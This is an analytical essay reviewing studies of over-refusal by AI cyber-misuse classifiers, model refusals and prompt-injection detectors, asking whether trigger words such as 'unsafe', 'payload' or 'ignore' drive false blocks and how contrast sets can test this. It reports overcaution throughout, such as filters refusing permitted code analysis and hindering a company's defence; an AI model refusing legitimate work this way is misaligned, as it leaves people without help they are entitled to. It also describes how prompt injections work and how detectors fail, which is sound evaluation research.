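Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused, using different sets of clues. They compared the classifiers by AUC, which here is the chance that a refused request scores higher than an answered one (ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5). The AUC was 0.572 with the eleven terms and the claims of authorisation together, and 0.827 with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, built so that similar texts get similar numbers. The researchers take the gap as evidence that the models respond to how close a request is in meaning to harmful content, and that simple keyword matching does not explain the refusals.

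The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because few requests contained any of the terms. The published rates fit only one set of whole numbers:

| Requests | Number | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a listed term | 118 | 36 | 30.5% |
| Without a listed term | 2,272 | 255 | 11.2% |
| All | 2,390 | 291 | 12.2% |

Only about 5% of the requests contained a listed term. For a clue that is either present or absent, the AUC depends on how much more common it is among refused requests than among answered ones:

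AUC = ½ + ½ × (36/291 − 82/2,099) ≈ 0.54

Adding the claims of authorisation raises the predicted AUC to about 0.56, close to the published 0.572. The low AUC is therefore roughly what would be expected from the study's own refusal rates, and it isn't evidence against the words having a strong effect in the requests that contain them.

A feature can affect refusals and still have a low AUC. Suppose the models had refused all 118 requests with a listed term, as a crude keyword filter would, and 173 others, keeping the total at 291. The AUC for the terms would still be only 0.70. Task category had an AUC of just 0.569 in the study, even though refusal rates ranged from zero for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening.

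These eleven terms can explain few of the refusals. Of the 291 refused requests, 255 contained none of them. The models refused 36 of the 118 requests that contained a listed term. If they had refused those at the same rate as the other requests, they would have refused about 13. The difference of 23 is about 8% of all refusals.

Other words could account for many of the rest. "Malware", "ransomware" and "attack" are not on the list, so a model that refused every request containing "malware" would have seemed, by this test, to be doing something subtler than keyword matching. An embedding would pick up that word along with the request's meaning, since the words of a text largely determine its embedding. Shared vocabulary could also explain why refused requests cluster together, because requests with similar vocabulary tend to be neighbours. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused request,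 32.7% were also refused, against 12.3% for answered requests. The study did not compare embeddings with a predictor that used every word in the request but ignored their order, which would have been a fairer test.

Campbell (2026), the study's lead author, puts the conclusion more strongly in a blog post, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*. Campbell blames "surface-level lexical cues" and writes that deeper reasoning often never happens once certain words appear. The data neither establish this nor rule it out. Campbell also reports that the models were somewhat more willing to help when a student described an attack already under way, but this advantage disappeared when the request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation.

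### Filters on newer models

The competition study examined models that refused in their own words. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all refusals on the leading commercial models now come from separate filters. They tested ten models in coding-agent software and recorded what stopped each request. On the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, provider filters and fallbacks to weaker models accounted for 5,586 of 5,614 refusals (99.5%). An earlier test of agents on offensive tasks, *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), also found that most models rarely refused by themselves. Six refused at most 5% of the time, although GPT-5.2 refused 62%.

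CyberDualEval gives an agent three requests for each of 430 vulnerable programs. One is to find and explain a flaw, one is to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and one is to write a working exploit. Three security experts rated each proof of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting it. Saebo and colleagues count all the analysis requests and the 157 requests for less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, which gives 587 safe requests and 703 risky ones.

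Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The most accurate of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, refused all 157 of the safe proofs of concept and only 5 of the 430 analysis requests. A policy of blocking every request for a proof of concept, which a provider might adopt on purpose, would explain almost all of its false refusals. In 18% of paired ratings, the experts disagreed about whether the proof of concept was safe or risky.

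Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of false refusals, and a ban on proofs of concept does not explain it. The model complied with 37.6% of the safe requests, so it also refused about 209 of the 430 requests for analysis. Anthropic's rule for the preceding model, Opus 5, lets users scan source code. If the same rule applies to Opus 5.5, these refusals were errors. All but five of the model's refusals were fallbacks, so the filter caused them.

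The analysis instruction was much the same across programs, so its wording alone can hardly explain why the filter blocked about half of these requests and allowed the rest. The cause was probably in the source code or the agent's own output. It could be alarming words in comments and function names, or equally the type of flaw in the program. The benchmark can't distinguish between these two explanations because it did not vary the words in the code.

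The timing of a block is also evidence of what triggered the filter. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate in 863 of 865 cases, which suggests that the request itself triggered it. Opus 4.8 worked through an average of about 247,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) before a refusal. By then the agent had read many files and written a lot of text, any of which might have triggered the filter.

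Opus 4.8 also refused 93.0% of the less dangerous proofs of concept but only 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. Its filter was evidently responding to something other than the experts' danger ratings. This may be because many of the lowest-rated cases are crashes caused by memory errors, while typical cases at the top of the scale involve passing commands to a web application or database. A filter would produce this pattern if it reacted to the vocabulary of memory errors, or if it treated memory errors as more dangerous than the experts did.

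### Changing the words around a request

Saebo and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison when they added a few sentences about the user's role or purpose to the same requests. They chose 50 of the programs and wrote four introductions, including one for a student and one for a security engineer. Opus 5.5 complied with 39 of the 73 safe requests in this subset when there was no introduction, and with 27 to 37 when there was one, depending on the introduction. The correct decision was the same each time because the technical task had not changed.

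The largest drop in compliance, of 12 requests, is hard to attribute to chance, but the smallest was only 2, and each condition was run once. Each introduction both described a purpose and added new vocabulary, such as "vulnerability" or "penetration test", so a drop could come from the words or from the filter treating the explanation as suspicious. Three of the other four models changed little, and the fourth, GPT-5.6 Terra, refused fewer of the risky requests.

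Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, describe a single pair of requests for identical actions on a company's cloud storage. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other because the preambles differed. Linder and colleagues consider this inconsistent because they want decisions to depend on a request's technical substance, regardless of its stated purpose.

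The pair is poor evidence of a lexical shortcut because one preamble was explicitly malicious. Under a policy that considers purpose, the two requests deserve different labels, so deciding them differently would not be an error.

False refusals hindered a company's defence in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical parts of its defence, and it switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The three open-weight models in CyberDualEval each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests, but they succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results could be checked.

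### What Fable 5's users reported

Users of Fable 5 have blamed particular words more directly. According to *False Positives*, an article on the IT news site it-daily, developers found that the model blocked a request or fell back to Opus if their prompts or project files contained terms such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" or "hook". The problem seemed to affect low-level work in C, C++ and Rust most, along with tasks involving Win32, the Windows programming interface. In one case, Fable 5 switched to Opus when asked to look for unused code.

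This is the closest we have to direct evidence about Rust's `unsafe` keyword, and it fits the invented example in the previous section. But `unsafe` tends to appear in files that also contain raw pointers, manual memory management and calls to C libraries. "Hook" often refers to code that intercepts another program's function calls, which both debuggers and malware do. A classifier that had learned to associate low-level code in general with misuse would block many of the same files, and a developer looking for the cause would probably notice the most alarming word first. The article gives no count of files with these words that passed, and no case in which removing one word changed the decision.

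Security professionals made similar complaints about their own vocabulary. In *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026), Varin Khera, a co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, said that legitimate prompts triggered the safeguards in the company's tests significantly more often than the roughly 5% false positive rate attributed to Anthropic. Khera named "CVEs" (entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and "impact analysis" as frequent triggers. Both claims about the rate could be right, because a security company's prompts are not typical of Fable 5's traffic. Khera published no test data, and some of the blocked prompts may have fallen into the dual-use categories that Anthropic blocks on purpose.

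When users complained in June, they had little means of checking whether a block was a mistake, because Anthropic had not yet published its detailed list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block. By that list, a block on Matt Suiche's request to "write secure code" was a mistake, and the block on a search for unused lines very probably was too. A block on a request to assess the impact of a CVE is harder to judge without the full prompt. The complaints also predate the stricter classifier that Anthropic introduced at the end of June.

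Silicon Canals describes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, whose sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, set off a classifier on practically the first turn. In some of them the only input was "Hello". Since the article is about Fable 5's restrictions on biology, the biology classifier seems a likelier cause than the cyber one.

No trigger word in the message "Hello" can explain that block, but one elsewhere in the session might. The classifiers also check stored memory and files, and a researcher who models diseases is likely to have project files full of biological terms. The block could therefore have come from a lexical shortcut, from a classifier that correctly identified the project's subject and applied a very broad policy, or from a technical fault unrelated to the text. The report does not include what else the model had processed,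 so it is not possible to tell which explanation is correct.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, but the spokesperson was responding to criticism of a different safeguard, which covered research on large language models. Independent testers also ran into blocks outside cybersecurity. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that the model refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many academic subjects. Unlike the complaints about trigger words, this is a rate on a known set of questions.

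### Similar complaints about Codex

Users have made similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a personal blog, Vaughan counts at least ten substantive reports of false positives on the product's GitHub page between April and July 2026. The reports came from people administering systems, maintaining their own code and defending networks. A separate cyber-risk classifier in Codex can send a request to a less capable model or hide the reply.

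Vaughan lists words that supposedly trigger the classifier, including "token", "authorization", "payload binding" and "mitigation", all of which are common in ordinary web development or project management. Vaughan claims that the classifier responds to which terms occur together, regardless of whose system the user is working on, so a request to fix a security check in one's own software scores about the same as a request to bypass the check in someone else's. Vaughan gives no scores for either request and cites users' complaints, but the claim needs a test. Vaughan also suggests that security terms build up over a session until the classifier blocks a harmless command. That would resemble the "Hello" case, but it is also an inference made without seeing inside the classifier.

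Developers' complaints about failed requests are a biased sample. A developer whose request fails may look for a suspicious word in it and file a complaint, but nobody reports that a request containing "payload" went through. Even if every complaint is accurate, together they can't show that requests with the word fail more often than similar requests without it. They are more useful as a source of words to test.

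The best-documented Codex failure probably had a different cause. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI released a version with new instructions for Guardian, an automatic reviewer that checks the agent's actions before they run. According to Vaughan, Guardian then began to treat ordinary code uploads to a developer's own private repository as data theft. OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later and described the fault in its release notes as a "prompting regression".

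An upload command contains no attack vocabulary, but it sends files to another computer, as a data thief would. Guardian seems to have misjudged the upload's purpose after a change to its written instructions, without any new training examples. OpenAI could therefore undo the mistake by restoring a piece of text, whereas removing a classifier's learned association between a word and a label usually takes new data and retraining.

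## Trigger words in prompt-injection detectors

Researchers can submit single sentences to many prompt-injection detectors and see the scores, which users of Fable 5 and Codex cannot do with those products' classifiers. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text meant to make a language model ignore its developer's or user's instructions, and either submits it directly or plants it in material the model will read, such as an email. A detector is a classifier that screens text for injections before the model acts on it.

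Prompt-injection detectors are the best-studied security classifiers that rely too heavily on trigger words. Several developers have released their detectors publicly, so researchers can change one word in a prompt and run the detector again. The correct label is also usually clear. For example, "ignore" is common in injections, but a programmer's question about whether to ignore a compiler warning is harmless under any policy.

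### The NotInject test

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. To find the words, Li and Liu ranked all words by frequency, separately for a collection of injections and a collection of harmless prompts, then picked those that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini removed candidates that seemed unrelated to attacks. Three people with security expertise rated the rest from 1 to 5 for how often they appear in attacks, and words with an average above 3 stayed on the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 prompts with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three. After a second automated check, people reviewed all the prompts to confirm that they were harmless.

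This procedure keeps words that people already suspect. It would probably discard "for" and "there", which Gardner and colleagues' statistic flagged in SNLI. A detector could therefore do well on NotInject and still rely on ordinary words.

Li and Liu compared each system's errors on NotInject with its errors on other harmless text and its success at catching injections:

| System (2024) | NotInject prompts wrongly flagged | Other harmless text wrongly flagged | Injections caught |
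|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

(InjecGuard is their own detector, which they retrained on extra harmless sentences containing words it had overreacted to.)

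PromptGuard wrongly flagged 336 of the 339 NotInject prompts, but it also flagged nearly three quarters of the other harmless text. Trigger words therefore may not explain most of its errors, or those of Deepset and Fmops. ProtectAIv2 provides clearer evidence of a trigger-word effect, because it flagged NotInject prompts about three times as often as other harmless text. It flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three.

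Subject matter may account for some of that rise. The prompts with one trigger word include 58 everyday queries and 16 technical ones, while those with three include 19 everyday queries and 41 technical ones. A detector that reacts to technical subjects would flag more of the prompts with three trigger words even if the trigger words had no effect.

### Taking the words out

Deleting the trigger words from the same prompts avoids this problem. Li, Yu and colleagues did this with the 113 three-word prompts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026). The last column below is calculated from their results.

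| Detector | Flagged with the trigger words | Flagged without them | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% | 85% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 53.9% | 23.8% | 56% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% | 18% |
| Fmops | 86.7% | 78.7% | 9% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% | 1% |

Li and colleagues call this causal evidence that trigger words drive the errors. The result is good evidence of that for Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAIv2, but it is evidence against it for Deepset, which flagged almost as many prompts after the words were removed. The test also lacks a comparison that removes three neutral words instead. Without one, it can't rule out an effect from the deletion itself, which can leave a broken sentence that might raise or lower the score.

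The paper claims that inserting a single trigger word increases false refusals by up to 50%, while inserting a neutral word does not. Its evidence is much weaker than this claim. It describes a sound design with three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word added, and one with a random technical term of similar length added. But it reports no figures for the versions with the random term, and the increases it does report come from comparing NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words with a different collection of harmless text.

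Lakera Guard shows the largest of these increases, 49.4 percentage points, but there is a further reason to doubt it. The later paper reports that the product flagged 58.5% of the 113 prompts, while Li and Liu had found a rate of 20.4% on the same prompts. Lakera Guard is a commercial service that its owner can change at any time, which may explain the difference. However, both papers give the same rate, 9.1%, for other harmless text. If the later paper copied that figure from the earlier one, the increase may come from comparing two versions of the product.

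Li and colleagues also asked language models whether prompts were injections, before and after training with StruQ and SecAlign, two of the defences that Li and Zhao studied. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 8 of the 113 prompts before this training, 14 after StruQ and 18 after SecAlign. Mistral wrongly flagged 3 before training, 17 after StruQ and none after SecAlign. StruQ also raised Mistral's error rate on other harmless text from 0.9% to 11.0%, so most of Mistral's increase on NotInject probably reflects a general tendency to flag text as injection. Defence training can evidently make a model more sensitive to these words, but it doesn't always.

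### Trigger words in a security context

*The Autonomy Tax*, published in March 2026, gives some evidence that the words around a trigger word matter. Li and Zhao divided their 61 harmless technical texts into 30 that use words such as "override" in general technical settings and 31 that use them alongside security terms.

| Defended model | General texts refused | Security texts refused |
|---|---|---|
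| Llama-3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

StruQ made Llama-3 refuse both kinds equally often. A model trained with SecAlign would accept a text on overriding timeout settings but refuse one on bypassing certificate validation in a development environment. Li and Zhao conclude that SecAlign trained the models to react to trigger words combined with security terms.

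That explanation fits the counts, but so does the simpler explanation that the models reacted to security terms alone. Every text in the set contains a trigger word, so the data cannot be used to tell which is right. The refusal rates are also weak evidence about technical documentation in general, because Li and Zhao chose these texts on the basis that undefended models had accepted them and defended models had refused them. The original Llama-3's perfect record is therefore a result of how the texts were selected.

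Even so, the contrast between the two kinds of text matters for testing cyber-misuse classifiers. A tester who tried "bypass" only in everyday sentences might find no effect and wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't rely on the word.

### Whether a clean score means weaker detection

*Safety Reconstructed* (September 2026) ran eight guard models on NotInject. Granite flagged 2 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word (1.77%), 6 of the 113 with two, and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). Chance is unlikely to explain this rise, although the shift toward technical subjects might explain part of it. Qwen3Guard rose from 0 to 4 and WildGuard from 1 to 3, which is too few to establish a trend. ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts but, as with the false refusal rate in CyberSecEval 2, a clean score means little without a measure of detection.

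ShieldGemma's clean score may reflect how little it flags. On six other benchmarks, its smallest and largest versions had average F1 scores of about 35 out of 100, the lowest of any model tested. (F1 combines the share of harmful items that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) The middle version scored 75, and the NotInject results are not labeled by version. LLaDA-Guard had the highest average F1, at 85, so its clean score did not come from flagging very little.

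LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. It chooses the label that makes the words easier to reconstruct, whereas most guards predict a label directly from the text. Because many words contribute to the result, a single word may be less likely to determine the label. However, the paper compares this method with ordinary label prediction on the same model only for detection, not on NotInject.

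The numbers may also be low because little in the models' training linked "ignore" with harm. All eight are general guards against content such as violence and hate speech, not dedicated injection detectors. Their F1 scores also don't measure how well they catch injections. In Li and Liu's test, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged one NotInject prompt but caught only 28% of injections.

For a general guard, a fairer test uses words related to the harms it is meant to detect. PHTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of these, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3. LLaDA-Guard's zero false-positive rate on NotInject therefore does not show that it is free of lexical shortcuts.

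A dedicated injection detector can have few false positives and still detect well. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, then counted the injections it caught in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for AI agents. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69% of the injections, and a detector from Horizon-Labs caught 82%. At their default thresholds, both flagged less than 1% of AgentDojo's harmless text. InjecGuard, by then renamed PIGuard, flagged 29.5% of it at its default threshold, and caught only 2% of injections when limited to 1% false positives.

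Within a single detector, catching more injections often means more false positives. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one detection technique increased the number of wrongly flagged NotInject prompts from 3 to 13. The technique treated synonyms as interchangeable, so harmless requests for instructions, such as those for a chemistry demonstration, looked like attempts to extract a model's own instructions.

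Sometimes no threshold makes this trade-off acceptable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three kinds of detector and tested them on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, all on topics close to security. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data flagged about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold, but in all five training runs, none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts.

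Even at the most favourable thresholds, the best neural detector had a false positive rate of 23%, and a simple model that counts words and word pairs had a rate of 24%. The neural detector's ability to take context into account barely helped. Shire and Kim suggest that the problem lies in the features the detectors learned, though they present this as an interpretation and not an established mechanism.

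### Cues other than words

A detector can pass a trigger-word test and still flag harmless text because of its format. Liu ran the correct steps for each AgentDojo task without any injected text and collected the harmless tool outputs, which are the text an agent receives when it searches a calendar or looks up a payment. PIGuard's developers had trained it to overcome trigger-word bias, but at its default threshold it would have interrupted 60% of the tasks. It gave the highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming a password update.

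Much of the problem there was the layout, not just the word "password". When Liu removed the field labels from a set of tool outputs and left the values in place, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate hardly changed. ProtectAIv2 also had much higher error rates on structured data than on prose. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 67% of those from a customer-service benchmark.

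An instruction's position can matter too. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and counted how often a model failed to give a usable answer to each. After SecAlign training, Mistral failed on 1% of first questions and 90% of second questions, compared with under 3% of each before training. The Llama-3 results are harder to interpret because its second question appeared in a section reserved for outside data, and these defences teach a model to favour instructions outside that section.

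### What carries over to cyber-misuse classifiers

A dataset of cyber-misuse requests is likely to overuse "exploit", just as a dataset of injections overuses "ignore", so classifiers trained on it can develop the same fault. Format also matters, since a classifier around a coding agent could handle "payload" correctly in a chat message and still block a harmless configuration file that contains the word.

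These percentages cannot be applied directly to cyber-misuse classifiers. Even among injection detectors, rates on the same 113 prompts ranged from 12% to 88%, so one detector's rate does not reliably predict another's. Most of these detectors also have fewer than 400 million parameters, whereas an AI company can build a cyber classifier on a much larger model and train it on different data.

Correct labels are also harder to establish in cybersecurity than in prompt injection. A sentence that uses "ignore" without trying to redirect the model is not an injection, whatever its subject. But "exploit" often names the activity that a cyber policy restricts, and a developer may block some harmless requests on purpose as a safety margin. A cyber version of NotInject would need requests that the written policy clearly allows, such as fixing a crash in a function called `parse_payload`. Otherwise,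 a high block rate could be due to the policy or the safety margin instead of the word.

Outsiders usually see only whether a deployed classifier blocked a request, not its score. If "payload" raised a score from 0.1 to 0.3 and the threshold were 0.4, testing the word alone would not trigger a block. The word would cause a block only in a request that already scored above 0.2 for other reasons. This may be why some developers see blocks in long coding sessions that they cannot reproduce with a single sentence.

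## Testing a suspected word with contrast sets

To check whether a word triggers blocks, a tester can submit the same harmless request with and without the word. If the classifier consistently blocks only the version with the word, the word caused the block, provided nothing else changed. That condition is hard to meet because removing a word often changes a request's meaning or subject, and in code it can stop the program from running. Researchers in other areas of language processing have developed much of this method and found several ways it can mislead.

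### Small edits that change the answer

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that people who build a dataset should also write contrast sets for it. To make one, an expert makes small edits to a test-set item, usually ones that change the correct label. For example, one item pairs two photographs with the statement that two chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats" makes the statement false.

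They then measure contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. This is a strict measure because a model that gives a fixed answer to certain words will get one item in a pair right and the other wrong. They wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. Four of the results, as scores out of 100:

| Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
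|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Checking statements about photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Reading comprehension with numbers (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Attaching phrases in a sentence (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task is the most similar to testing a trigger word. The final phrase describes the talks in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but it describes the demanding in "They demanded talks with great urgency". With two plausible choices per sentence, random guessing would get both sentences right 25% of the time. The parser got both right 17.3% of the time. Its answers mostly followed a fixed bias toward certain words, even when the rest of the sentence required the other answer.

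On four datasets, Gardner and colleagues answered items that someone else on the team had edited and did nearly as well as on the originals (93.9% against 94.3% for film reviews, with a largest drop of 6.8 points on another dataset), so the edits had not simply made the items harder. Most edits took between one and three minutes. The editors did not look at a model's output while they worked, because editing until a model fails produces a test of that model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues also warn that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a failure reveals a fault but a pass shows only that these particular edits did not expose one.

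Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had paid crowd workers to make similar edits. The workers rewrote positive film reviews as negative ones, and the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A simple classifier that weighs individual words, trained on 1,707 original reviews, scored 80% on other originals and 51% on rewritten ones, which is no better than guessing. It had learned to count "romantic" as praise and "horror" as criticism. The workers had left such words alone, because a film's genre is not an opinion of it. BERT lost much less, falling from 87.4% to 82.2%. (Kaushik and colleagues also used the rewritten reviews as training data, which is a repair and not a test.)

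These edits change the correct label and keep most of the vocabulary. Testing a trigger word also requires edits that change the word but keep the label. Gardner and colleagues contrast their method with adversarial examples, in which an edit changes the model's decision but not the correct answer. A trigger-word test also leaves the correct answer unchanged, but the tester chooses the word in advance and applies the edit to every request, which gives a failure rate. Searching for any edit that changes the decision shows only that a failure exists.

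### From hate speech to refusals

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used contrasting cases to test content moderation. They interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate and asked what moderation systems get wrong. From the interviews and earlier research, they built 29 tests with 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, and eleven contain harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

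Google Jigsaw's Perspective, a commercial moderation service, correctly labeled 89.5% of the hateful cases but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 96% of statements that negate hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", and 72% of reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility. But it handled profanity almost perfectly in both hateful and harmless sentences. A system can thus rely on some words regardless of context but take context into account for others, so a good result for "payload" would be weak evidence about how it handles "exploit".

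SiftNinja, another commercial service, shows the clearest sign of a lexical shortcut, since it evidently reacted to certain slurs however the speaker used them. It caught only 9% of the hateful cases, and almost none that lacked a slur, but it flagged half of the cases with hateful slurs and 81% of those with reclaimed slurs.

Newer systems have not solved this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation models and four general language models on 300 social media posts that each contain one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had labeled each post. No system's verdicts reliably matched their labels, and explicit definitions of reclaimed use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The comparison is less controlled than HateCheck's because most of the posts are separate texts, not edited pairs. The study also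 counts any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as a judgment that the slur is derogatory, even if something else in the post triggered it.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea, previously used in moderation, to chatbots' refusals. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe contrasts made by minimal edits, such as replacing the process with a person. Llama 2 with its original system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of them but complied with 64% of the unsafe questions.

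Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to words like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. This is plausible, particularly because Llama 2 fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed a violent act in a game, a film or another safe setting. But training cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the system prompt reduced the same model's full refusals from 38% to 14%.

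XSTest also lacks the comparison that would isolate the word's effect. It includes questions about how to kill a process and how to kill a person, but not how to stop a process. A model that refuses the question about killing a process might also refuse one about stopping it, because it refuses questions about interfering with running software. XSTest therefore measures how often models refuse safe questions that contain alarming words, but not how many of those refusals the words caused.

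Later work has kept XSTest's mix of safe and unsafe prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) provides 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts and marks the words in each that are most likely to cause a refusal, so a tester knows which word to change. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses XSTest prompts in English and five other languages. *Safe Transformer* (2026) shows why testing on unsafe prompts alone is not enough. Its safety classifier refused 99.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but allowed only 32% of the safe ones.

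In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that a model had refused and replaced one word with a synonym not associated with harm. Across eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so editing alone does not explain the drop.

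This is good evidence that single words cause some refusals of harmless requests. It doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary traffic, because Zhang and colleagues started with prompts that the models refused and used the models' internal activity to choose which word to replace. They also tested chat models' own refusals, not separate classifiers. Even under these favourable conditions, many refusals remained after one substitution, so those refusals probably depended on other words or on the request as a whole.

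### Crossing the word with the purpose

A full test varies two things independently, whether the word is present and whether the purpose is harmful:

| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `unsafe` present | Fix a compiler error in a graphics library. Correct decision: allow | Develop malware that involves similar low-level code. Correct decision: block |
| `unsafe` absent | The same repair, without the keyword. Correct decision: allow | The same category of malware work, without the keyword. Correct decision: block |

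Comparing the two rows within a column shows how the word affects the classifier's output when the purpose stays the same, and comparing the two columns within a row shows whether the classifier can distinguish purposes when the word stays the same. A filter that blocked every request with `unsafe` would be right in two of the four cells.

The same filter would look perfect on a dataset that contained only harmful requests with the keyword and harmless requests without it (the top right and bottom left cells). The invented training data for `unsafe` came close to this. A test set needs reasonable numbers in all four cells, even though some are rare in real traffic.

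The column comparison requires changing words, and the row comparison requires changing the purpose while keeping the vocabulary. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 provides natural examples of changes in purpose. It blocks debugging malware but allows reverse engineering it, and it blocks writing an exploit for a known vulnerability but allows repairing the vulnerability. A classifier that makes the same decision on both requests in a pair is relying on their shared subject or vocabulary.

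Templates make it easier to write many such pairs. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses shared sentence patterns, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number, and changes only the person. It also sorts prompts by the action the user wants, because users can request different actions in similar sentences. In a security test, this would separate "explain this crash" from "reproduce this crash", which could receive different labels.

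### Taking `unsafe` out of a working program

Many suspected words in code are names that the programmer chose. A tester can rename the function `parse_payload` to `parse_message` throughout a project without changing what the program does. But `unsafe` is a Rust keyword with no synonym, and the compiler rejects the program if a tester deletes it from around an operation that requires it.

A request about the broken program is still harmless, and programmers do sometimes forget the keyword. But the compiler's error message itself contains the word "unsafe", so a realistic version of the request would include the word after all. Each way around this problem changes something else:

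| Edit | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the keyword | All the other text | The program no longer compiles |
| Write an equivalent safe function | The language and the user's aim | Raw pointers and names such as `get_unchecked` disappear too |
| Translate the code into C | The user's aim and the low-level memory work | Almost every other token in the code |
| Add the word to a comment in safe code | The program's behaviour | The comment has a meaning of its own |

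The safe function is the most natural substitute. For example, `unsafe { *v.get_unchecked(i) }` reads an item from a list without checking that the list is long enough, and `v[i]` does the same with the check. If the classifier blocks only the first, the cause may be the `unsafe` keyword, the word "unchecked" or the missing check. Many uses of the keyword also have no safe equivalent, including direct calls to most C libraries, so a test built on this edit would leave out much of the code whose developers complained about Fable 5.

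The substitute can also differ less from the original than it appears to. According to the documentation of a code-checking tool in Fuchsia, Google's operating system, safe functions often maintain conditions that unsafe blocks elsewhere depend on, and a macro, a piece of code that writes other code during compilation, can create an unsafe block that never appears in the source file. A file without the keyword "unsafe" may therefore still do unchecked work.

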